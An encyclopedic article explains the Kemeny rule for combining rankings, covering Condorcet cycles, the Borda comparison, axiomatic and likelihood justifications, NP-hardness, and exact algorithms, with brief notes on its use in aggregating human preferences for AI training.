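# The Kemeny rule for combining rankings, and its use in aggregating human preferences for AI

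## How the Kemeny rule turns many rankings into one

The Kemeny rule combines several people's rankings of the same options into a single ranking. It compares every possible order of the options with the voters' rankings, pair by pair, and returns the order that contradicts the voters least often. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make joint decisions when their members' preferences differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when the people who judge an AI model's answers disagree, training on their judgments amounts to combining preferences. AI researchers have therefore begun to look at voting rules. In *RRC* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the idea behind the Kemeny rule in training, to order several answers when an AI judge's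 pairwise verdicts on them contradict one another.

### Thirteen voters and a cycle

Suppose 13 voters rank three options, a, b and c. From top to bottom, six voters rank them a b c, five rank them b c a, and two rank them c a b. Social choice theorists call the full collection of rankings a *profile*. The Kemeny rule needs only the *pairwise counts*, which are the numbers of voters who rank each option above each of the others. Eight voters rank a above b (the six with a b c and the two with c a b), and the other five rank b above a. Similarly, b beats c by 11 to 2, and c beats a by 7 to 6.

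Most of the 13 voters prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. This pattern is called a *majority cycle*. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but no single ranking agrees with all three majorities. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this effect in eighteenth-century France. He also held that if an option beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, the group should choose it. Such an option is now called a *Condorcet winner*. The 13 voters don't have one, because each option loses to one of the others.

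In 1770, Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda presented the French Academy of Sciences with a method that gives an answer with or without a cycle (Young and Levenglick, 1977, *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*). Under the *Borda count*, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Option a earns two points from each of six voters and one from each of two, for a total of 14. Option b earns 16 and c earns 9, so b comes first, although eight of the 13 voters prefer a to b. An option's Borda score is also the sum of its pairwise counts (8 + 6 for a, 5 + 11 for b), and b finishes ahead of a because 11 voters prefer b to c, while only six prefer a to c.

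The Kemeny rule starts from the same counts but scores whole rankings instead of single options. It uses the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance between the rankings a b c and b c a is 2, because a is ahead of both b and c in the first ranking and behind both in the second, while b is ahead of c in both. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Here, swapping a with b and then with c turns a b c into b c a.

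A *Kemeny ranking* is a ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. For a b c, the six voters who gave that ranking add nothing to the total. The five with b c a add 2 each, and so do the two with c a b, for a total of 14. The table gives the total for each of the six possible rankings. Its middle columns show how many voters agree with the ranking about each pair.

| Ranking | a and b | a and c | b and c | Agreements | Disagreements |
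|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 8 | 6 | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| b c a | 5 | 7 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| b a c | 5 | 6 | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| c a b | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 22 |
| a c b | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| c b a | 5 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 25 |

The Kemeny ranking is a b c. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule therefore pick different winners from identical information.

### Least distance is most agreement

Agreements and disagreements add up to 39 in every row of the table, and something similar holds for any profile. Let there be $n$ voters with rankings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and $m$ options, and write $N(x,y)$ for the number of voters who rank $x$ above $y$. The total distance of a ranking $r$ from the voters is

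$$D(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(r,r_i)=\sum_{x \text{ above } y \text{ in } r} N(y,x),$$

where $d$ is the Kendall tau distance. The sum on the left goes voter by voter and counts the pairs on which each voter disagrees with $r$. The sum on the right goes pair by pair and counts the voters who disagree. Both arrive at the same total. The total agreement is

$$A(r)=\sum_{x \text{ above } y \text{ in } r} N(x,y).$$

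Every voter either agrees or disagrees with $r$ on each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$A(r)+D(r)=n\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $r$ (it is 13 × 3 = 39 in the example), so a ranking that minimizes total distance also maximizes pairwise agreement. One can compute with whichever is easier.

Counting agreements makes it easier to see how the rule breaks a cycle. No ranking can match the majority on all three pairs, which would score 8 + 11 + 7 = 26, so every ranking overrules at least one majority. Overruling the 7 voters who put c above a, in favour of the 6 who do not, lowers the score by one point, so a b c scores 25. Overruling the majority for a over b lowers it by three points, and overruling the majority for b over c lowers it by nine. In a cycle of three options, the rule always overrules the narrowest majority.

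With more options, the rule may have to overrule several majorities. It picks the order that agrees with the most votes, even if another order overrules fewer majorities. Monjardet's *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics* gives an example with seven voters and four options, where majorities prefer b to a, a to d, d to c, and c to b, forming a cycle. The order b a d c overrules only one majority, the 5 to 2 for c over b, and gets 27 agreements. The order c b a d overrules two, for a over c and for d over c, each by 4 to 3. It gets 28 agreements, the most of all 24 possible orders, so it is the Kemeny ranking.

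Condorcet proposed resolving a cycle by deleting the majority verdicts with the fewest votes behind them, one after another, and keeping what remains. Monjardet notes that this instruction is ambiguous when there are more than three options. He adopts Georges-Théodule Guilbaud's 1952 reading, that Condorcet was looking for the coherent ranking with the most votes supporting it. On that reading, Condorcet's method and the Kemeny rule are the same.

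The Kemeny rule can also be described geometrically. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, plots each ranking as a corner of a cube, with one coordinate for each pair of options. The coordinate is +1 if the ranking puts the pair in one order and −1 if it puts the pair in the other. For three options, six of the cube's eight corners are the possible rankings and the other two are the possible cycles. The average of the voters' corners is a point inside the cube, and Zwicker proves that, of the corners that are rankings, the Kemeny ranking is the one nearest to that point in straight-line distance. With coordinates for a over b, b over c and c over a, the 13 voters average out at (3/13, 9/13, 1/13). The nearest corner is (+1, +1, +1), which is the cycle. Flipping any one coordinate gives a ranking, and flipping the third adds the least distance because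 the voters' average is closest to zero there. This gives (+1, +1, −1), which is the ranking a b c.

### What swapping neighbours shows

Suppose a ranking puts y immediately above x, but a majority of the voters prefer x to y. Swapping the two changes the order of no other pair, because every other option stands above or below both of them. The swap therefore raises the ranking's agreement by exactly the margin of the majority for x, so the original ranking cannot have been a Kemeny ranking.

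A Condorcet winner, which beats every other option by majority, therefore always comes first. If another option were immediately above it, swapping the two would improve the ranking. For the same reason, an option that loses to every other comes last. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking, because it has the larger count on every pair.

Checking neighbours is not enough to find a Kemeny ranking, though. In the running example, both b c a and c a b pass the test, since every option beats the one directly below it, but they score only 23 and 17. In a cycle, an option can lose to one further down the ranking that is not its neighbour. For example, the first option can lose to the last, and only the full total takes this into account.

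The swap also shows one way ties arise. If as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x, swapping the two as neighbours leaves the total unchanged, so a Kemeny ranking that places them side by side ties with the ranking that swaps them. Suppose one voter ranks the options a b c and another ranks them b c a. Both put b above c, but they split on whether a belongs above b and whether it belongs above c. The position of a therefore doesn't affect the total, and the rankings a b c, b a c and b c a tie with four agreements out of six.

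Rankings can tie under the Kemeny rule even when an odd number of voters rules out an even split on any pair. If one of the six voters with a b c changes to b a c, the majority for a over b shrinks to 7 to 6, the same as the majority for c over a. Overruling either majority now lowers the score by the same amount, so a b c and b c a both score 24. The example had one Kemeny ranking before the change and now has two, with a at the top of one and at the bottom of the other. Because such ties can occur, formal definitions let the rule return a set of rankings. Zwicker counts every option that tops one of them as a winner, which here means a and b. Muravyov (2013), who writes about the rule's use in measurement, warns that the set can contain considerably more than one ranking. Anyone who needs a single ranking then has to add a tie-breaking convention to the Kemeny rule.

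### Kemeny's distance, and the choice between median and mean

According to Young and Levenglick, Kemeny wanted to illustrate how the axiomatic method could serve the social sciences, and his problem was to find a consensus among experts who had each ranked the same alternatives. He planned to first decide what the distance between two rankings should mean, and then find the ranking closest to the experts' rankings.

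*A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) lists the five conditions Kemeny imposed on the distance between rankings. First, the distance must be a metric: never negative, zero only between identical rankings, the same in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third ranking. Second, if one ranking lies between two others, its distances to those two must add up to the distance between them ("betweenness"). Third, renaming the options must not change the distance. Fourth, options that both rankings place identically at the top or at the bottom must not affect it. Fifth, the smallest distance above zero must be 1. Only one distance meets all five conditions. Kemeny stated this result in 1959, and the proof is in his 1962 book with J. Laurie Snell.

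Kemeny allowed rankings with ties, where the smallest step is from "x above y" to "x level with y". Swapping two neighbours takes two such steps, so it counts as 2. Between rankings without ties, his distance is therefore twice the Kendall tau distance, and the same ranking is closest under either measure.

The Kemeny distance counts a swap at the top of a ranking exactly as much as a swap at the bottom, and Can and Storcken's proof shows that this follows from betweenness. There are two shortest routes from a b c to its reverse, c b a. One goes through b a c and b c a, swapping the top two options, then the bottom two, then the top two again. The other goes through a c b and c a b, swapping the bottom two, then the top two, then the bottom two again. Betweenness makes both routes as long as the direct distance, so two top swaps and one bottom swap must equal one top swap and two bottom swaps,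 which is possible only if the two kinds of swap have the same length. Someone who cares far more about who comes first than about who comes last therefore has a reason to reject the Kemeny distance, and betweenness is the condition to reject. Can and Storcken also showed that one of the five conditions, the one about identical tops and bottoms, follows from the other four.

Kemeny used the distance between two rankings to define two possible ways of combining many, based on the median and the mean in statistics. For a list of numbers, the median minimizes the total distance to the entries, and the mean minimizes the total *squared* distance. Similarly, the median of the rankings $r_i$ is the ranking $r$ that minimizes $\sum_i d(r,r_i)$, and the mean is the one that minimizes $\sum_i d(r,r_i)^2$. Kemeny left the choice between them open.

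For the 13 voters, the mean and the median are both a b c, but the mean only narrowly, with a sum of squares of 28 against 29 for b a c. The two methods disagree if the two voters with c a b are removed. Six voters with a b c and five with b c a remain, and a now beats both b and c by 6 to 5, so a is a Condorcet winner. The median is a b c, with a total distance of 10 against 11 for b a c. The sums of squares are 20 for a b c and 11 for b a c, so the mean puts b first, in an order that none of the 11 voters gave. Squaring makes one voter at distance 2 count as much as four voters at distance 1, which favours a compromise that leaves everybody slightly dissatisfied. The Borda count also gives b a c here.

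Young and Levenglick chose the median because of a similar conflict. They argued that it is better for collective decisions because it always respects a Condorcet winner and the mean does not, which Kemeny had not mentioned. They also proved that the median is the only rule with a certain short list of properties. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) report in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that later researchers called the median simply Kemeny's rule and almost entirely ignored the mean. They think the mean was dismissed too quickly, because not every use of rankings is an election. In the 11-voter example, the median matches the six voters' ranking exactly and ignores the other five voters, which is normal for majority voting but strange for an average.

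## The axioms and the probability model that lead to the rule

Young and Levenglick base their case for the median on a theorem published in 1978, which shows that the Kemeny rule is the only rule returning rankings that is neutral, consistent and Condorcet. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all options alike. *Consistency* means that if two separate groups of voters reach the same ranking, the merged group must reach it too. If ties give each group several rankings, the merged group must return exactly those that both groups returned.

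The Condorcet condition applies to alternatives that are neighbours in the resulting ranking. If a majority prefers x to y, the rule cannot return a ranking with y immediately above x. If x and y tie, and the rule returns a ranking in which they are neighbours, it must also return the same ranking with x and y swapped. The condition implies that a Condorcet winner comes first, but it also applies to alternatives within a majority cycle.

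The Kemeny rule meets the Condorcet condition by the swapping argument above. It is consistent because a ranking's total distance to two merged groups is the sum of its total distances to each group. A ranking with the smallest total distance to each group therefore also has the smallest total distance to the merged group, and another ranking can tie with it there only if it ties in each group.

### Why the theorem is about rankings and not winners

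Young and Levenglick also proved that no Condorcet rule that returns winners rather than rankings can be consistent when there are three or more options. Suppose such a rule picks a from the 13 voters. Eleven more voters arrive, six ranking the options a c b and five ranking them c a b. Among the newcomers, a beats c by 6 to 5 and b by 11 to 0, so a is the winner, and consistency requires a to be the only winner among all 24 voters. But a and c now tie at 12 votes each, and both beat b. Young and Levenglick require a Condorcet rule to name every unbeaten option as a winner, so it must name both a and c. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks b or c from the original cycle, because each of them also loses to another option and a suitable second group can be added.

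The Kemeny rule gives a b c for the first group and a c b for the second. The groups agree on the winner but not on the ranking, so consistency of rankings does not restrict the result for the merged group, where the rule returns a tie between a c b and c a b. This is how asking for rankings avoids the contradiction. However, consistency then protects only groups that agree on the entire order, which is a demanding condition when there are many options. It also fails when people use the Kemeny rule only to pick a winner.

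### How the proof works

Young and Levenglick first show that the result can depend only on the pairwise margins. Suppose two profiles have the same margins, and a third group of voters has exactly the opposite margins. Merging the third group with either profile makes every pair tie. The rule must then return all possible rankings, because swapping two neighbours in any ranking it returns must give another ranking it returns. Merging all three groups adds the first profile to a group for which the rule returns every ranking, so the result must be the first profile's. The same merger also adds the second profile to such a group, so the result must be the second profile's. The two profiles therefore have the same result.

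With three options, the rest of the argument is short enough to carry out on the 13 voters. Split them into three groups:

| Group | What the majorities say | Rankings the rule must return |
|---|---|---|
| One voter each with a b c, b c a and c a b | A cycle, with every majority 2 to 1 | a b c, b c a, c a b |
| One voter with a b c, one with c a b | a beats b, and c ties with both | a b c, a c b, c a b |
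| Four voters with a b c, four with b c a | b beats c, and a ties with both | a b c, b a c, b c a |

In the cycle, the Condorcet condition rules out a c b, b a c and c b a, because each has an option immediately above one that beats it. Neutrality treats the other three rankings alike, since renaming a to b, b to c and c to a leaves the margins unchanged. The rule must return at least one ranking, so it returns all three. In the group of two, c can swap with any neighbour, so it can stand anywhere, but b can never stand above a. The group of eight works the same way. Only a b c appears in all three rows, so by consistency it is the result for the 13 voters, derived without using distance.

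For more than three options, Young and Levenglick treat the margins as coordinates of a point. Consistency makes the set of points that lead to a given ranking convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A flat boundary, or hyperplane, can then separate the regions of two different rankings. Using the results for three options, the proof shows that for suitable pairs of rankings, the boundary's equation must give equal weight to the margin of every pair of options on which the two rankings disagree, and no weight to the other margins. The boundary therefore lies where the two rankings have the same total agreement with the voters, as under the Kemeny rule.

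They prove a stronger result by replacing the Condorcet condition with a much weaker one, that an option tied with every other option can stand anywhere in the ranking. Only three neutral and consistent rules satisfy this condition: the Kemeny rule, its exact reverse, and the trivial rule that always returns every ranking. Requiring the rule to return only the voter's own ranking when there is a single voter eliminates the last two.

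The argument for the Kemeny rule therefore depends heavily on how ties are treated, which is open to dispute. In the earlier example of two voters with a b c and b c a, the Kemeny rule allows a in any position, while the Borda count and the mean both return only b a c. One can reasonably think that an option ranked first by one voter and last by the other belongs in the middle. Lederer and colleagues proved a parallel theorem for the mean, which they call the squared Kemeny rule. Their theorem keeps neutrality and consistency, replaces the Condorcet condition with a proportionality condition for profiles containing two different rankings, and adds continuity, meaning that enough copies of one profile outweigh any other. Both rules satisfy neutrality and consistency, so those two axioms alone do not settle the choice between median and mean.

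### Removing an option

In 1988, Young gave a second characterization, which replaces the Condorcet condition with a requirement about removing options. This requirement builds on Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the order of two options in the result to depend only on how voters rank those two. Arrow's theorem implies that no reasonable democratic rule satisfies this condition for three or more options. The Kemeny rule also violates it. In the running example, the rule ranks a above c, but if b is removed, c beats a by 7 to 6 and their order reverses.

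Young's weaker requirement is *local stability*: removing options from the top or bottom of the result must leave the order of the rest unchanged. If the result is a b c, for example, removing c must leave a above b, and removing a must leave b above c. The Kemeny rule meets this requirement because any reordering of the remaining options that increased their agreement with the voters would also have increased the full ranking's agreement. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) states Young's theorem as follows: only the Kemeny rule satisfies neutrality, equal treatment of voters, consistency, stability at the top, stability at the bottom, and unanimity (if all voters submit the same ranking, the rule returns it). A later theorem in *Consistent ranking* uses milder conditions on merging voters and changing the set of options to characterize a larger family of rules, which includes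 the Kemeny rule and scoring rules such as the Borda count.

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates this benefit of the Kemeny rule with an example of 100 voters and six options. Each of a, b and c beats each of d, e and f. Young imagines that strategists added d, e and f as red herrings. The Borda count ranks all six options c a b d e f, but without the last three it ranks them b a c, reversing the order of a, b and c. The Kemeny rule ranks a b c at the top with or without d, e and f. Young concludes that nobody can manipulate the rule by adding inferior options that end up at the bottom or attractive but infeasible ones that end up at the top.

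That protection does not extend to options that end up in the middle of the ranking, so whoever decides how many similar options to list can decide the winner. Suppose four near-copies replace c, and every voter ranks them side by side in the same order. Social choice theorists call such options *clones*. A ranking with a first, then b, then the clones now has 41 disagreements with the 13 voters. Putting b first, then the clones, then a gives 40, the fewest possible. The narrow majority for c over a now counts four times, once for each clone, and outweighs the majority for a over b, so b comes first even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

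Voters can also get a worse result by voting. If c is replaced with just two clones, c and d, the Kemeny ranking is a b c d, with 23 disagreements against 24 for b c d a. If two more voters then submit the ranking c d a b, each adds four disagreements to a b c d but only three to b c d a, which now wins with 30 disagreements against 31. By voting, the two have replaced a at the top with b, their last choice. The rule therefore fails *participation*, the requirement that voting honestly should never leave a voter worse off than not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner fails participation.

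Local stability does not protect against dishonest voters either. A theorem in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) bounds how much a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. With m options, a voter under the Kemeny rule can, in some profiles, multiply their utility by a factor of about m(m−1)/2 − m or more, which is 35 for ten options. The factor cannot exceed m(m−1)/2, which is 45 for ten options. Other rules that minimize a score based on the same distances, including the squared Kemeny rule, reach that upper limit, so the Kemeny rule is at best slightly less exposed to misreporting.

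### The most likely true ranking

The other main argument for the Kemeny rule treats votes as evidence. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995) contrasts the modern view of voting, as a way to combine different preferences and values, with Condorcet's view that voters differ because they make errors of judgment. On Condorcet's view, there is a correct answer, and a good voting rule is likely to find it.

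With two options, this favours majority rule. Suppose 55 of 100 voters choose a and 45 choose b, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right. If a is the better option, this vote is about 58 times as probable as it would be if b were better. Statisticians call choosing the hypothesis that makes the observed data most probable *maximum likelihood*.

For more options, Condorcet assumed in 1785 that there is a true ranking, and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. Judgments are independent across voters and across pairs. If the true ranking is a b c, then eight of the 13 voters judged a and b correctly and five did not. For b and c, eleven were right and two were wrong, and for a and c, six were right and seven were wrong. The probability of these judgments is

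$$p^{8}(1-p)^{5}\cdot p^{11}(1-p)^{2}\cdot p^{6}(1-p)^{7}=p^{25}(1-p)^{14}.$$

The exponents are the agreements and disagreements of a b c with the voters. The same calculation for any ranking $r$ gives $p^{A(r)}(1-p)^{D(r)}$. Since $A(r)+D(r)$ is the same for every ranking, the likelihoods of two rankings $r$ and $s$ have the ratio

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{A(r)-A(s)}.$$

The fraction is greater than 1 whenever p is above one half, so the ranking with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny ranking, is always the most likely. We can find it without knowing p, but p affects how confident we can be in the result. At p = 0.6, a b c is only 2.25 times as likely as the runner-up, b c a, but about 86 times as likely as c b a.

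This argument is also connected to consistency, because the likelihoods of two independent groups multiply, so a ranking that is most likely for each group is most likely for both together. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that a rule that violates consistency cannot be the maximum-likelihood rule for any model in which voters err independently.

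### Testing the assumptions

A voter who judges each pair independently can end up with a cycle, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. With three options, this happens with probability p(1−p), or 24% at p = 0.6. The chance that all 13 voters avoid a cycle is then under 3%. Since voters normally submit rankings, the independence assumption cannot literally describe them. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) partly defends the assumption on the grounds that someone making their best guess about each pair may well produce a cycle, so one can drop the requirement that each voter's judgments form a ranking.

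The alternative is to keep the rankings and drop independence between pairs. The *Mallows model*, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957, does this by making a voter's ranking less probable the further it is from the true one. If $r_0$ is the true ranking, a voter submits $r$ with probability

$$P(r\mid r_0)=\frac{\theta^{d(r,r_0)}}{Z},$$

where $d$ is the Kendall tau distance, $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\theta$ means more accurate voters. The probability of a whole profile is $\theta^{D(r_0)}/Z^n$, and $Z$ does not depend on which ranking is the true one. The most likely true ranking is therefore again the one with the smallest total distance, so the argument for the Kemeny rule survives without independent pairs.

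The Mallows model also drops the assumption that all pairs are equally hard to order. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) gives a voter's chance of ordering any pair correctly as 1/(1+θ), but this is exact only for neighbours in the true ranking. With three options and θ = 2/3, a voter orders neighbours correctly 60% of the time and the top and bottom options about 66% of the time, which makes sense because the best and worst are easier to tell apart. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) uses the model to calculate how often the truly worst of three options becomes the Condorcet winner. As in Condorcet's result for two options, the chance of this mistake approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

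Unequal competence is a more serious problem. Young explains that the best rule then weights each voter by log(p/(1−p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. In his example, two members of a central bank's committee have been right 90% of the time and three others 60% of the time, so each of the first two should get about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. Even small differences can change the result. If the five voters with b c a are right 62% of the time and the other eight 60%, b c a overtakes a b c as the most likely ranking. The ordinary Kemeny rule gives everyone the same weight, which is the best choice only if voters are equally competent or nobody can tell who is better.

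Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a different error model leads to the Borda count instead of the Kemeny rule. In their model, the chance that a voter puts the truly best option in a given position halves with each step down the ranking, and the option most likely to be the best is the Borda winner.

### The likeliest ranking can have the wrong winner

Young's 1988 article, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, shows that even if Condorcet's model is correct, the most likely ranking need not begin with the option most likely to be the best. In an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters, c beats both a and b by 31 to 29, and b beats a by 37 to 23. Option c is the Condorcet winner, and the Kemeny ranking is c b a, with 99 agreements, but c need not be the option most likely to be the best.

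To find the chance that c is best, add the likelihoods of the two rankings that start with c. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, this sum can be compared directly with the sum for b. The rankings c b a and c a b have 99 and 85 agreements, while b c a and b a c have 97 and 95. When p is close to 1, c b a is much more likely than any other ranking, so c is the most likely to be best. When p is close to one half, each extra agreement adds roughly the same small amount to the likelihood, so b is more likely to be best because its two rankings have 192 agreements in total, compared with 184 for c.

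The Borda count also puts b first, with 66 points to 62 for c. The two results match because both rankings that start with an option include all of its pairwise counts, which add up to its Borda score. The other two options appear once in each order, so they add the same 60 agreements whichever option comes first. In this example, b is more likely than c to be best when p is below about 0.56. For the 13 voters, b is more likely than a to be best when p is also below about 0.56, even though a b c remains the most likely ranking. Condorcet's model thus supports the Borda count when voters are barely more accurate than a coin toss and the group needs only a winner.

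### Errors of judgment and differences of taste

Young argues that the Kemeny rule suits two kinds of disagreement. If voters differ because some are mistaken, it finds the ranking most likely to be true. If they differ in taste or values, there is no true ranking, but the rule still returns the median of their opinions, which he considers the best compromise.

Young's argument for the median uses 41 voters, of whom 21 rank the options a b c, five b c a, four c a b and eleven c b a. The median is a b c, the ranking of an outright majority, but the mean is b a c. Young objects that the eleven c b a voters pull b above a mainly because they also put c first, which sets them far apart from the majority. He argues that their view of c should not give them extra influence over the order of a and b. This objection is good if the group is deciding each pair by majority, but weaker if it wants an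 average, since the median again ignores everyone outside the majority.

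## Why the ranking is hard to compute, and how it is computed anyway

With three options, anyone can find the Kemeny ranking by scoring all six possible rankings. Scoring one ranking stays quick with more options, but the number of possible rankings grows very quickly. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. The number of voters matters much less, because adding voters doesn't enlarge the table of pairwise counts.

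There is almost certainly no fast method for computing the Kemeny ranking that works for every profile. The number of possible rankings does not by itself make the problem hard. Sorting 20 numbers also means picking one order out of 2.4 billion billion, and a computer does it instantly without trying them all.

### The 1989 result

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" is fast to check given the right evidence. "Does some ranking have at most 14 disagreements with these voters?" is such a problem, because anyone given a ranking such as a b c can quickly count its disagreements. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Many scheduling, routing and packing problems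 in NP still have no known fast method after decades of attempts, so most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method that always works.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989) that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and so is finding the winner under a voting scheme by Lewis Carroll. On his web page *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi notes that a candidate's term could expire before anyone had worked out that the candidate won. The 1989 article also suggests "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. Young and Levenglick's theorem gives such a result for rankings, since any rule that satisfies their three axioms is NP-hard to compute.

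### Turning arrows into voters

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually translates a known NP-hard problem into it, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the known one. For the Kemeny rule, the known problem is *feedback arc set*. Given a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between some of them, the task is to reverse as few arrows as possible so that no cycles remain.

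Each point becomes an option, and each arrow from u to v becomes two voters. The first voter ranks u first, v second, and then the remaining options in some order. The second ranks those remaining options in reverse order, then u, then v. Both prefer u to v, which gives u a margin of 2 over v, and they disagree on every other pair, so those votes cancel.

With k arrows there are 2k voters. If no arrow joins two options, k voters prefer each one, so the pair adds k disagreements to any ranking. A pair with an arrow adds k − 1 disagreements if the ranking follows the arrow and k + 1 if it does not. For m options, the total is therefore

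$$D(r)=k\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2}-k+2\cdot(\text{number of arrows that } r \text{ contradicts}).$$

Only the last term depends on the ranking. Reversing the arrows that r contradicts makes every arrow point down the ranking, which leaves no cycle. Conversely, any graph without a cycle has a ranking that all its arrows follow. The Kemeny ranking therefore gives the smallest set of arrows that must be reversed to remove every cycle. For the cycle from a to b to c and back to a, the construction produces six voters, and the smallest total is 9 − 3 + 2 = 8.

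Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, credits Bartholdi and colleagues with the reduction from feedback arc set that gives every arrow a margin of 2. Using paired voters to produce such margins is a standard method that David McGarvey introduced in 1953.

### Three voters are enough

This construction needs many voters, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for small numbers of voters. With two voters, either voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. It contradicts the other voter only on the pairs where the two disagree, and any ranking must contradict one of them on each of those pairs.

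In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who wanted to combine the results of web search engines, proved that the problem is NP-hard with four voters. Peters's simple explanation is that placing an extra point in the middle of every arrow does not change how many arrows need reversing, and that four voters are enough to produce any graph of this form. Adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change any margin, so the problem is also hard for every larger even number of voters.

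Proving hardness for odd numbers of voters took longer. An odd number of voters cannot tie, so every pair of options has an arrow and the construction can no longer leave pairs blank. Georg Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), which left three and five open. In July 2026, Peters settled both by proving that the problem is already hard with three voters. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the reduction, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

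Both proofs start from *maximum cut*, the problem of dividing a graph's points into two sides so that as many connections as possible run between the sides. Peters replaces each point with six blocks of options. The majorities among these blocks form cycles, so every order of the blocks overrules some of them, and exactly two orders overrule them as little as possible. These two orders represent the two sides the point can be on. Each connection adds two more options, which cause fewer disagreements if the points it joins are on different sides. The Kemeny ranking minimizes disagreements, so it gives the best division.

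Deciding whether a given option wins, meaning that it comes first in some Kemeny ranking, is probably even harder. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that this problem is among the hardest in a class called *parallel access to NP*. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) describes this class, in which a fast algorithm may use a hypothetical solver for NP problems but must submit all its questions at once. For the 13 voters, it could submit two questions for each total from 0 to 39, one on whether any ranking has at most that many disagreements and one on whether any ranking with option a first does. The smallest total with a "yes" is 14 for both questions, so option a wins. Madarasi showed that this result, too, holds with only three voters.

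Checking a supposed Kemeny ranking is also hard. Producing a better ranking refutes it, but in general no short proof is known that a better one does not exist.

### Exact methods

One exact method builds the ranking from smaller sets of options. Let $C(S)$ be the fewest disagreements possible among the options in a set $S$. If x comes last in the set, every voter who prefers x to another option y in the set adds a disagreement, so

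$$C(S)=\min_{x\in S}\Big[C(S\setminus\{x\})+\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{x\}}N(x,y)\Big].$$

For the 13 voters, the best order of each pair gives 5 disagreements for {a, b}, 6 for {a, c} and 2 for {b, c}. Putting c last adds 7 + 2 disagreements to the 5 for {a, b}, for a total of 14. Putting a last adds 8 + 6 to the 2 for {b, c}, for a total of 16, and putting b last adds 5 + 11 to the 6 for {a, c}, for a total of 22. The best ranking is therefore a, then b, then c.

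This method, a form of *dynamic programming*, saves work because it solves each set once, however many rankings contain it. Twenty options have only about a million subsets, but each additional option doubles that number, so 50 options have about a million billion.

For larger problems, researchers usually turn to *integer programming*. Let $c_{xy}$ be 1 if the ranking puts x above y and 0 otherwise. The program is

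$$\min \sum_{\{x,y\}}\big(c_{xy}N(y,x)+c_{yx}N(x,y)\big)$$

subject to

$$c_{xy}+c_{yx}=1,\qquad c_{xy}+c_{yz}+c_{zx}\ge 1,\qquad c_{xy}\in\{0,1\}$$

for all distinct x, y and z. The constraint on three options rules out cycles. Without it, the solver would follow all three majorities in the running example and report 13 disagreements, which no ranking achieves. Since every pair has an order, ruling out cycles of three options also rules out longer ones. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs to decide and 323,400 of these three-option constraints.

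In 2006, integer programs could sometimes rank 40 options in seconds, but some random profiles with 40 options and five voters were too hard for a 3 GHz Pentium computer. Much of the progress since then comes from settling the order of some pairs of options before the solver starts. According to *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes* (Phung and Hamel, 2024), if there are ten options and more than 90% of voters prefer x to y, every Kemeny ranking puts x above y. But in some profiles with ten options, 80% of voters prefer x to y and every Kemeny ranking still puts y above x.

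In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) therefore also look at the options that could stand between the two. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x. Moving x up to just above y gains the margin of x over y and loses at most the margins by which the options in between beat x. Moving y down to just below x works similarly. If either move always improves the ranking, x must be above y in every Kemeny ranking. Each pair decided this way leaves fewer options that could stand between other pairs, so repeating the test can decide more pairs.

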